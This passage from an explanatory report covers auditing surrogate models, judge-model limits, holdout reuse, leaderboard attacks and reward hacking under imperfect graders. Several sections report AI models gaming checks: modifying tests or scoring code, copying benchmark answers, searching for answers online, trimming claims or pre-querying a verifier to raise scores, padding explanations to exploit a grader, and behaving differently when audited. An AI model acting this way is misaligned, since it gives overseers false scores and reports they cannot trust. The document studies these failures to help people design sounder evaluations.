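To audit regret, Ma and Zhao test two materials in each round, the champion of a pool and one new random candidate. The *champion statistic*, q, is the rate at which the new candidate beats the champion by more than ε. The probability that a pool of N contains something better than its champion by more than ε is at most Nq, because each of the N members is like a new candidate compared with the champion of the rest, and any of them could win. The laboratory therefore needs to show that q is at most ρ/N. With N = 100, ρ = 10 percent and δ = 5 percent, this takes 2,995 rounds, or 5,990 tests, in which the new candidate never wins by more than ε.

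Testing random pairs for reversals would take far more measurements. Suppose one material in 1,000 is superb and gets a fairly high score, while another one in 1,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. Only about two random pairs in a million contain both kinds, but a pool of 1,000 contains both about 40 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the model picks a worthless one. A pair audit needs on the order of N²/ρ tests because it has to find such pairs directly.

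Could some other audit avoid the factor of N? Ma and Zhao prove that none can, even if the auditor knows every score and can choose freely which candidates to test. For pools of 100 and ρ = 10 percent, their argument works like this:

1. The model gives low scores to half of all candidates. Divide that half into 250 families, each making up one candidate in 500.
2. In the harmless world, every material has the same value, so any choice is fine.
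3. In each of 250 other worlds, one of the low-scoring families is excellent and everything else is as before. A pool contains a member of that family 18 percent of the time, and the model almost never chooses it. The auditor should therefore reject the model in all of these worlds, approving it with probability at most δ.
4. An auditor who approves the model at least half the time in the harmless world has to behave differently in each of the others. But a world looks harmless until the auditor tests something from its excellent family. So in the harmless world, the auditor must test each family with probability at least ½ − δ.
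5. One test covers only one family. The expected number of tests is therefore at least 250 × (½ − δ), or about 112 when δ = 5 percent.

In general the minimum is about (½ − δ)N/4ρ, so it grows as N/ρ. The champion audit grows at the same rate, apart from the factor ln(1/δ). Still, 112 is far below 5,990, and Ma and Zhao leave the exact constant as an open problem. A better audit might need many times fewer measurements, but the number would still grow with the size of the pool. The value floor avoids that growth because it is a weaker guarantee. In all 251 worlds, it would correctly describe the champions but give no information about the excellent family.

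The champion statistic is also stricter than necessary, because a new candidate that beats the champion counts against the model even if the model would have scored it higher and chosen it. With no tolerance and no ties, a new candidate beats a perfect model's champion in one round out of 100, so the bound Nq is 1 and guarantees nothing. In one of Ma and Zhao's simulations, with several nearly tied peaks, the bound never fell below about 0.73 even for a perfect model. They note that counting only the new candidates that the model scores below the champion would fix this without extra measurements, but their reported results use the stricter count.

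The laboratory also has to divide its tests between training the model and auditing it. In a simulation with 12,000 candidates, the way to get the near-best guarantee at N = 100 and ρ = 10 percent with the fewest tests was to train on 600 random candidates and use 6,742 tests for the audit. When the researchers trained on the candidates the model rated highest, as many search methods do, they needed 1,800 training tests instead of 600. To choose well, a model must also learn that other regions are worse, which it can't learn from tests of top-rated candidates alone.

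### The best of a list, or anything above a bar

When testing one material gives no information about the others, a surrogate can't reduce the number of tests needed to certify the best material on a fixed list, because any untested material could be the best. If tests are noisy, close contenders mean many more measurements, for the reason given in the case of A and B. Ma and Zhao certified a near-best choice from a list of 1,152 candidates, with a tolerance of 5 percent of the range. All ten runs were correct, but they averaged 480,555 measurements each, or about 417 per candidate.

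Structure in the problem can reduce the number of true measurements needed, as it did for Sui and Tang. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, study a team that has to choose between AI reviewers. One verified answer shows whether each reviewer was right about that question. An obvious surrogate, the reviewers' accuracy when they work alone, can be useless here. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone, but when they reviewed another model's drafts, one ended with 762 correct answers and the other with 813. In a study of 48 electricity forecasts, two procedures disagreed about only five reports, and checking those five proved that the procedures were exactly tied.

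That saving came from knowing which answers could affect the choice. Predicting the unchecked answers added little. An audit guided by such predictions used 6.9 percent fewer verified answers than the best fixed order of checking in one experiment and 1.2 percent fewer in another. Bui and Mai also construct cases in which a single check would settle the choice if you knew which question to check, but every valid search needs an average of (n + 1)/2 checks among n unresolved questions in the worst case.

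The calculation changes if any material above a threshold will do and new candidates take no effort to generate. If 1 percent of candidates clear the threshold, random testing finds an average of one per 100 tests, and Ma and Zhao prove that no method without a surrogate can do much better when candidates share no structure. With a surrogate, we can score 100 candidates and test only the highest-scoring one. On the benchmark of 15,625 neural-network designs, that candidate was in the top 1 percent about a quarter of the time, so each success took about four measurements instead of 100, which is the 25-fold reduction that Ma and Zhao report. On a smaller task, the reduction was 33-fold.

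The saving leaves out the 200 measurements used to train the surrogate and the 120 used for the audit. With those included, it is 6-fold for a campaign that needs 25 good designs, 14-fold for 100 and 23-fold for 1,000. From about the fourth good design, the surrogate requires fewer total measurements than random testing. These figures slightly understate the saving, since around 30 of the 120 audited champions should themselves be in the top 1 percent. A more serious caveat is that Ma and Zhao compare the surrogate with random testing. A search that learns from its own measurements could beat random testing without a separate surrogate, so the advantage over good existing practice is probably smaller.

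The laboratory could get this saving without an audit, because it tests every champion before using it and would soon notice if they were poor. With an audit, it can learn in advance whether the search is worth running. It needs the audit only if it wants to use champions it hasn't tested.

### How well the champion statistic predicts regret

Ma and Zhao tested their theory on three tasks where they knew every true value. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning programs, with 1,152 and 576 options, and the third was the neural-network benchmark. They trained 432 surrogates of six types, half of them on data from only the worse half of the options. They checked how well different quality measures predicted each surrogate's regret in pools of 100. The table shows the range of rank correlations.

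| Measure | Two settings tasks | Neural-network designs |
|---|---|---|
| Champion statistic, many rounds | 0.89–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Champion statistic, 120 rounds | 0.81–0.94 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Reversal rate in random pairs | 0.68–0.86 | 0.56–0.77 |
| R² | 0.59–0.80 | 0.33–0.38 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because, with enough rounds, the champion statistic nearly simulates the surrogate's later use and so should predict the result. The second row is a fairer test because a laboratory could realistically make the 240 measurements it requires, and the champion statistic still beat R² in every condition. R² did reasonably well on the two simpler tasks, but a user couldn't have known from R² when it would fail.

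All three tasks are small and computational. None involves a physical experiment, where tests can be biased as well as noisy, or candidates as varied as the plans of an AI agent. Ma and Zhao have released software for running audits, but they hadn't released the code and data behind these experiments when they published the paper. The claim that R² is a poor guide in practice depends on these experiments, though the proofs don't.

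### Estimating an average with a model's help

A user can estimate an average, such as the mean absorption of a catalogue, by combining a surrogate's predictions with a small random sample of true measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) averages the predictions over a large set and subtracts their average error, estimated from the sample.

Suppose the laboratory scores 10,000 materials and gets an average of 55. It tests 100 of them at random and finds that the model's scores are 4 points too high on average, so it estimates the true average as 51. If absorption and scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1 point. Using the 100 tests alone, the margin would be about 2 points, and the laboratory would need about 385 tests to match the combined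 estimate without the model. The method is valid for any model because the random sample corrects the model's average error.

The gains in real applications vary. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. For a question about gene activity, they needed 764 instead of 900. If the predictions are poor, the original method can do worse than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight that is near zero when they don't help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses this weighted version to compare automatic metrics by how much human labeling they save.

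The true measurements have to come from a suitable sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing the model's training data to estimate its error makes the margin of error too small. If an item's chance of being measured depends on its unknown value, every method tested there gives biased results. A laboratory that has tested only its most promising materials therefore can't use those tests to correct the average for the whole catalogue.

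### When the judge is no better than the model

AI developers face this problem when, because human labels are expensive, they have a judge model grade thousands of another model's answers and use a few human labels to correct the judge's errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's answers, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled questions and assumes the judge is right at least half the time.

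A judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, r² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

A high rate of agreement doesn't ensure a high correlation. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer is right 90 percent of the time but provides no information. A judge with the same accuracy that catches half the wrong answers must also reject some right ones. Its r² is about 0.2, which makes 100 labels worth about 125. A judge with the same accuracy that catches every wrong answer must reject an equal number of right ones, and it makes 100 labels worth 180.

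Without any labels, the judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets those 80 right and 5 more, and another gets them right and 15 more. Each extra right answer differs from the judge's answer, so the judge gives the first model 95 points and the second 85.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on two benchmarks with models from 2024, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Their theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the graded model, so it applies equally to newer judges and models. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could multiply the effective number of labels by up to 20. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

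A surrogate can save 96 percent of the measurements in Ma and Zhao's search, while a judge saves at most half, because the two are used for different tasks. The judge helps to estimate an average in which every question counts equally, so it can only reduce the noise. The surrogate in the search is used to choose which candidates to measure. When only one candidate in 100 is good enough, random testing wastes nearly all its measurements, and even a mediocre surrogate can avoid most of that waste. On the neural-network benchmark, surrogates trained on 200 measurements had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 with the true values. As a rough guide, Dorner and colleagues' formula implies that such surrogates would save at most about half the measurements needed to estimate the designs' average accuracy.

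Both results apply if the laboratory tries to audit its champions with fewer tests by letting a second model grade some of them. The limit applies because the failure rate is an average over pools. If 95 percent of champions are acceptable, a second model that grades no more than 95 percent of champions correctly can't reduce the number of tests by more than half.

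## What happens when the search adapts to the evaluator?

The guarantees so far assume that the model and the source of candidates stay the same after the audit. In practice, laboratories retrain their models, competitors learn from each score they receive, and suppliers find out which candidates a buyer's model scores highly. Even without an opponent, a laboratory can come to trust a surrogate without justification if it counts the surrogate's predictions as test results.

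### A model that confirms itself

Suppose the laboratory must choose between material 417, which scores 92 but absorbs 71, and material 38, which scores 85 but absorbs 88. It plans to test both repeatedly until their margins of error no longer overlap. If the tests have a standard deviation of 5 points and the laboratory wants 95 percent confidence, a formula in Ma and Zhao's paper gives a margin of just under 3.5 points after 53 tests of each material.

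To save time, the laboratory enters the model's scores in the record as if they were test results. After 53 entries for each material, the averages are exactly 92 and 85, the ranges no longer overlap, and the laboratory certifies number 417. It has run no tests, and its regret is 17 points. Repeating a real test narrows the margin because independent errors tend to cancel, but the entries for each material are copies of one prediction and all have the same error.

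Ma and Zhao prove that no guarantee that holds for every surrogate can cover a procedure that counts predictions as measurements. Their proof uses one worthless candidate, one perfect candidate, and a model that swaps their values. The procedure can then certify the worthless candidate with probability one, without any true measurements. The same failure can affect an AI agent that compares policies using a store of past results, if it counts simulated episodes in the store the same as real ones. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search that relied on a biased surrogate without testing reported a value of 0.43 for a choice that was worth 0.34.

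Their remedy is the rule described earlier, that the laboratory may use predictions to propose what to test but only true measurements to certify. We can see why this works for any surrogate by imagining a table, fixed before the search begins, that lists the result of every test the laboratory could run on each material.

1. Choose margins wide enough that, with 95 percent probability, every running average in the table lies within its margin of the true value. The chance of error allowed for the k-th average shrinks like 1/k², so the total stays below 5 percent however long the testing continues.
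2. The model has no effect on the table. It can only influence which entries the laboratory uncovers, and in what order.
3. If all the averages lie within their margins, the best material's upper limit never falls below another material's lower limit, so the laboratory never eliminates it. A material whose lower limit exceeds every other upper limit must be the best.

An adversary who designs the model knowing every true value can still only waste tests. In the same experiment, a search that took its proposals from the biased surrogate did worse than random search for about 320 of its 340 measurements, but its recommendations were still based on real results.

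The proof requires that the searcher be unable to change the table. In November 2025 the US standards agency NIST described evaluations in which AI models had modified the tests or the scoring code, which amounts to rewriting the table. The rule can allow some use of predictions in certification. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses them safely by correcting them with a random sample of true measurements.

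### When a license expires

Once retraining has voided a license, the laboratory can't renew it with the new model's own predictions, since that would be self-confirmation.

A license weakens gradually as the source of candidates changes. Let β be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new sources give to any event. We can pair draws from the two sources so that they differ with probability β. A pool of N new candidates then matches a pool of old ones with probability at least 1 − Nβ, so the change adds at most Nβ to the failure rate. For pools of 100 and an original failure rate of 5 percent, a β of 0.1 percent raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 15 percent. A β of 3 percent raises the bound above 100 percent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

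Ma and Zhao measured what happens on the benchmark of 15,625 neural-network designs. They licensed 12 surrogates with value floors that up to 20 percent of champions could fall below, then mixed extra weak designs into the source.

| Shift β | Champions below the old floor | Champions below a renewed floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7–18% | 6–18% |
| 10% | 6–19% | 6–15% |
| 20% | 7–22% | 6–16% |
| 39% | 8–27% | 6–12% |

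The old licenses lasted much longer than expected from the bound. Each renewal took 120 measurements, the same as the original audit. In another experiment, the goal changed from accuracy on one image dataset to accuracy on two others. All 24 renewed licenses held, with 6 to 13 percent of champions below the floor. This was a mild test because the designs rank almost identically under all three goals.

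The shift in the table was also mild because it added weak designs, which seldom score highest in a pool of 100 and so rarely change the choice. An optimizer instead shifts the source toward candidates that the model overrates. If someone who has found a worthless structure with a top score supplies 3 percent of the candidates, a pool of 100 contains at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The failure rate then rises to at least 95 percent, although β is no larger than in the first row.

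The theory behind these licenses assumes independent draws from a fixed source, which a capable optimizer doesn't produce. When a program alters structures step by step, each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. The laboratory could treat a complete run of the program as a single draw and test the final candidates from 300 separate runs. The assumption then holds if the program starts afresh each time and works the same way after the audit. A supplier who remembers earlier results doesn't start afresh, and an agent that can tell an audit from real use may behave differently once the audit is over.

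### Reusing a test set

True measurements can also lose their value when a search uses them repeatedly. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a *holdout*, a random set of examples with known answers, to measure a predictor's accuracy. The first measurement is unbiased because the predictor doesn't depend on the holdout. If the researchers use the result to choose their next predictor, that predictor does depend on the holdout, so its measured accuracy can be biased.

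In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to demonstrate the problem. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, and split them into a training set and a holdout. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a predictor. It was over 63 percent accurate on the holdout, although no predictor could do better than 50 percent on new data.

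An attacker doesn't even need to see the examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) considers a competition that reports the score of each submitted list of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote for each answer. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the vote should score about 61 percent. If the attacker had fixed 1,000 lists in advance, we could be 95 percent confident that every score was within 4 points of the list's true accuracy. The vote exceeds this margin because it uses the earlier scores. Its excess over 50 percent grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels, while the error for fixed lists grows only as √((ln k)/n).

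One way to limit the damage is to give the search less information about the holdout. With a holdout of 10,000 examples, the chance that a fixed predictor's score is off by more than 3 percentage points is at most about 3 in 100 million. A search that has received b yes-or-no answers could have arrived at any of 2ᵇ predictors, so this limit must be multiplied by 2ᵇ. After 20 answers it is about 3 percent, and after 25 it exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing.

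The Ladder stays accurate over many more submissions by making most answers uninformative. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve at most about 100 times. A list of those improvements contains everything the participant has learned from the leaderboard, even after thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows no faster than about (ln k/n)^(1/3). Raising k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but raises this bound by only about a quarter. When they rescored 1,785 submissions from a real competition with the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed.

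The simplest version assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The guarantee therefore depends on blocking duplicate accounts.

Dwork and colleagues designed a more general tool called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, which compares the two sets' answers to each question. It returns the training answer if they roughly agree; otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise and deducts one from a budget. It can answer a number of questions exponential in n, the size of the holdout, provided that the number of answers revealing overfitting grows more slowly than n². In the noise experiment it prevented the false discovery, and in a second experiment with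 20 informative attributes the analyst still found a good predictor. Both experiments used less cautious settings than the proof requires.

These methods allow only limited probing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program with n data points can accurately answer many more than n² questions from an adversary who knows the data's true distribution and adapts to each answer. Thresholdout stops when its budget runs out, and the Ladder doesn't report the score of every submission.

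### Leaderboards for AI models

Ordinary reuse of a benchmark has often done less harm than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on old benchmarks have largely carried over to new test sets. It proposes that successful strategies usually have short descriptions, which leave little room for details of the test set. Its experiments with AI research agents on eight datasets support this explanation, but the same agents could overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data.

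Agents under pressure to raise a score may exploit the answers if they can access them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user sees only the agent's score on a public file that includes the answers, and keeps asking the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, 403 runs raised the score through shortcuts without improving performance on a hidden evaluation, mostly by copying the public answers or training on them. Stronger models took shortcuts more often, and greater pressure made agents take them sooner. Explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped this behavior.

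Developers can also use an evaluator's scores to choose among versions of a model. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

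Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training data from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test built from similar questions. Some of that gain may reflect real improvement at what Arena users want, but it isn't evidence that the models improved at anything else. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

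### Agents with a stake in the score

A person who benefits from a high score can change how they work as well as what they submit. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this in 1991 for jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a supplier's chemist will work ten hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between improving a material's absorption, which is easy to test, and its durability, which isn't. The material's value is the product of the hours she spends on each. If the supplier asks for an even split, the value is 5 × 5 = 25. If it adds even a small bonus for absorption, she spends all her time on absorption and perhaps works two extra hours, so the value is 12 × 0 = 0. The best contract here has no bonus, even if the absorption test is perfectly accurate. A bonus does less harm when work on one task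 makes the other easier. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

Computer scientists study a related problem, *strategic classification*, in which a decision-maker announces a rule and people then change their measured features to pass it. Suppose the laboratory buys any material that scores above 80, and a sale is worth $10,000 to the supplier. Before any tampering, scores equal true absorption. Suppliers can raise a score without improving absorption, at $1,000 per point. They will pay for up to ten points, so materials with true absorption just over 70 will pass.

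The laboratory can raise the bar to 90. Now only materials worth more than 80 pass, but suppliers of good materials have to pay for useless tweaks. If another supplier can add points for $500 each, it can afford to add 20, so its materials worth just over 70 pass again. No single bar suits both suppliers, and the rule partly selects for skill at tweaking.

The laboratory may also want suppliers to adapt to the rule. If real improvement costs $800 a point and tweaking costs $1,000, suppliers will improve their materials, and a high score will still indicate high absorption. If the cost of tweaking falls to $600, they will tweak instead. The laboratory therefore needs to score features that cause good absorption, not just accompany it, and it needs tweaking to cost more than real improvement.

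An adversary can exploit a score even when the evaluator offers it no reward. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that selects options whose errors serve its own goal, knowing that the evaluator will then choose among them. Suppose a supplier earns royalties on a patented additive. All its materials absorb 60, and the model scores half of them 10 points too high and half 10 points too low, whether or not they contain the additive. The supplier sends 50 materials with the additive that the model overrates and 50 without it that the model underrates. The model's average error on this batch is zero, but the highest-scoring material always contains the additive. The supplier could use the same method to favor materials with a defect that the model doesn't score.

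Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cobra effects, where the evaluator's own incentive gives the agent its motive. The agent may then change something the evaluator overlooked, as the cobra breeders did, or just search harder for high scores, like the supplier who tries 500 recipes and submits one.

### Secrecy, random checks and inspections

Keeping the evaluator secret makes it harder to target an error directly, but blind selection can still find one. Every published score also reveals something about the evaluator, which is how the majority-vote attack works without access to the hidden labels.

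A secret test may also resemble public material too closely. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test AI reasoning on visual puzzles, use private puzzles for official scores. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), models can now overfit to these private puzzles because they are so similar to the public ones. The organizers couldn't determine whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional.

Test questions and answers can also leak to the models being tested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which developers have not yet tuned for particular uses, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers across 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for these examples changed the models' ranking. NIST reports that Scale AI caught other models searching for benchmark answers online during the test, and that blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks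 lowered performance by about 15 percent.

Randomization works best if the evaluator draws the check after the agent has committed to a submission. Freivalds' test of matrix multiplication depends on this order. Similarly, a student who knows that an exam will cover one of ten topics, but not which one, has a reason to study all ten. But randomizing among checks that all miss the same flaw doesn't help catch it, just as the student has no reason to study an eleventh topic that the exam never covers.

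Random inspection can deter cheating without a true measurement of every submission. Suppose cheating gains a supplier g if the laboratory doesn't inspect and costs it a penalty F if it does. With inspection probability p, cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ pF, or p ≥ g/(g + F).

For a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $90,000, inspecting one submission in ten is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. This works only if the inspection reliably detects cheating, the laboratory can collect the penalty, and the supplier cares about the penalty. A supplier who can recognize an inspection in advance can behave well just for that submission. A penalty also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as a blind search that happens to land on one of the model's errors. If a single failure would be catastrophic, inspecting 10 percent of submissions leaves a 90 percent chance of missing it.

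### Putting a check under pressure

A check may have a clean record because nothing has tried to beat it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, developed a way to find out. They studied an AI agent that designs machine-learning programs and gives reasons for its choices, such as which input features matter. Their check reverses a stated choice, for example by removing a feature and retraining, then measures how much accuracy falls. The agent's score is roughly the average fall per claim. They identify four ways such a check can fail:

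- *Silence*: the check gives no usable reading, perhaps because every fall in accuracy is too small to distinguish from noise.
- *Untested*: the check has so little influence on the search that the agent has no reason to game it.
- *Claim minimization*: the agent raises its average by making fewer claims. If two of eight claims matter and each causes a fall of 4 points, the average is 1 point. Dropping the other six claims raises it to 4 without changing the program.
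- *Oracle exploitation*: the agent queries the check before committing and keeps only the claims that pass.

To detect the second failure, they calculate a *pressure ratio*, which is the average amount that the check adds to the search's objective, divided by the standard deviation of the programs' accuracy during the run. In their earlier system, the ratio was only 0.007 to 0.089 across six tasks, partly because a rule in the code reduced the check's weight when accuracy was low. On one task, the average weight was about a third of the value in the settings. When the ratio is this low, an absence of gaming is not evidence that the check is robust.

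Lee and colleagues increased the weight until the ratio reached about 64 on one task, but the agent still didn't make fewer claims. When they explained the scoring rule and told it to state fewer claims, it cut the number by 18 to 35 percent on four of the six tasks. This showed that the agent could use the shortcut, although the search hadn't found it. Lee and colleagues attribute that failure largely to the design of the experiment, because the feedback didn't mention the number of claims and the runs were short, with at most 38 proposals. High pressure therefore doesn't make a test fair if the search has little chance of finding the weakness.

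When the agent could query the check up to four times before committing to each proposal, it made fewer claims on four of the six tasks and a larger share of them passed, but most of these changes were within normal variation between runs. On a credit-scoring task, the share that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent, while the score on data the agent hadn't seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Special scoring rules for small programs may explain part of that fall. The study also used only one AI model and one check, which the researchers had designed themselves. Still, the pass rate alone would have suggested that the agent's explanations had improved.

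## What happens when AI models are trained against imperfect graders?

An AI model in training has far more chances to find a check's weaknesses than the agent in Lee and colleagues' experiments had. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Even a small training run can involve more than 100,000 graded answers. If the grader wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, the update makes similar answers more common. The grader then repeats the mistake more often, and later updates make those answers more common still.

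*Reward hacking* means raising the grader's score by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Developers usually can't see it happening, because they don't know the true reward and the grader's score rises either way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the clearest sign, a rise in the grader's score while an independent measure of quality falls. Quality can also stay the same. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt raised the share of an AI system's explanations that a judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

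### An experiment with a known true reward

To observe hacking directly, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built a task whose true reward a computer can calculate exactly (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026). The model has to explain an access-control policy's decision in two to four sentences. These policies allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all.

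A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if the decision would stay the same whatever the other features were. A *minimal reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that appear in some minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

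One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. It had a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so its true reward was 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gave it a perfect 1, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters against the exact grader and seven kinds of flawed grader. Each run had 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The exact grader scored every explanation in every run, but its scores didn't affect training in the runs with flawed graders. The final test used 96 cases from four policies that the model hadn't seen in training. The model started with an average true reward of 0.731.

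The table also gives each grader's *selection error*, the probability that it gives the higher score to whichever of two explanations has the lower true reward. Tied scores count as half an error. Where the table lists two final rewards, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| What the grader does | Selection error | Final true reward | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | improved |
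| Checks only sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | hacked |
| Checks only recall | 0.193 | 0.692 | hacked |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 | starved |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0.821 | diluted |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | diluted |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | 0.641 | diluted |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | harmless |
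| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | harmless |
| Asks an AI judge which features the text cites | 0.090 | 0.865 | harmless |

Training with the exact grader raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations by citing more features, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length monitor would have missed the padding. The recall grader can't detect padding either, and training with it led to a score of 0.974 but a true reward of 0.692.

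When the grader checked only the stated decision, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same score, leaving no above-average explanation for the model to learn from.

Random misreading weakened the training signal. Because there are ten features, each with a 15 percent chance of being misread, at least one feature was misread in about 80 percent of explanations. The damage also depended on the training method. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates, the true reward fell to 0.083 with 15 percent noise, and to 0.401 even with the exact grader.

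The harmless graders often gave explanations the wrong score but seldom ranked two explanations in the wrong order. By the end of one run, the grader with a missing rule was scoring explanations 0.375 too low on average, yet the true reward had risen to 0.840.

### What an audit predicted, and what failed to replicate

Researchers can measure selection error before any training by giving the grader test explanations that cite known features. Selection error resembles the reversal rate that follows from the ordering theorem, and both measures work because an update depends on which answers in a group score higher than others.

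Selection error alone doesn't explain the results, because the grader that checks only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency grader. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error, s, by u, the share of steps in which the scores within a group differ. A short trial run is enough to estimate u. Damage is the true reward lost in comparison with the exact grader, and it roughly followed

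damage ≈ 1.81su for graders that score too high on average, and 0.77su for graders that score too low.

In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.207. The actual loss was 0.204. For the starved model, the formula gives about half the actual loss.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that generous graders do 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones for the same amount of misranking that reaches the model. But the recall grader and the 15 percent noise grader had almost the same selection error and did similar damage to the model, 0.18 for recall and 0.19 and 0.22 for noise. The generous grader looks worse only because it did its damage in half as many effective steps.

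The AI judge was a better test of the audit. It scored the untrained model's explanations at 0.884 when they were worth 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But the audit found few ranking errors, and after training the model did as well as those trained on exact rewards. This was a single run. The researchers also did the audit behind the formula only after the original training runs, so the formula describes those runs after the fact rather than predicting them.

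They then recorded their predictions and repeated the experiment with different software, two models and eight configurations. The sufficiency grader did some damage in all ten new runs, exceeding two standard errors in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. Both constants in the formula also fell by more than two thirds. Generous graders still did more damage per unit of su, but the ratio could plausibly be from 1.0 to 10.5.

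As predicted, a more capable model was easier to corrupt. When the researchers gave the weaker of the two models more preparatory training, the damage rose from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. A grader that appears safe with a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one.

The padding also carried over to real access-control policies that the model had never seen. On these policies, the padding model had the highest combined score of six versions, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. The reward formula is exact, but it barely penalizes citing every feature when most of them matter to a decision. So even in this experiment, people chose the "true" reward, and it could fail to penalize padding.

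### Random errors and exploitable errors

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much error a grader can have. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. For a random share of problems, they reversed every test result for every answer. With up to 20 percent of problems reversed, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0 percent reached with correct grading. At 30 percent, it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the true loss at 20 percent could be as high as 2.9 points.

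A short calculation explains this tolerance. Reversing all the scores in a group reverses the update, so an update that would have moved the model by A moves it by −A. If this happens with probability p, the average update is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At 20 percent noise, the average update is 60 percent of its normal size but still points in the right direction. At 50 percent noise, the average update is zero. Reversing 10 percent of individual answers did more harm than reversing 10 percent of whole groups, probably because it scrambles the ranking within a group.

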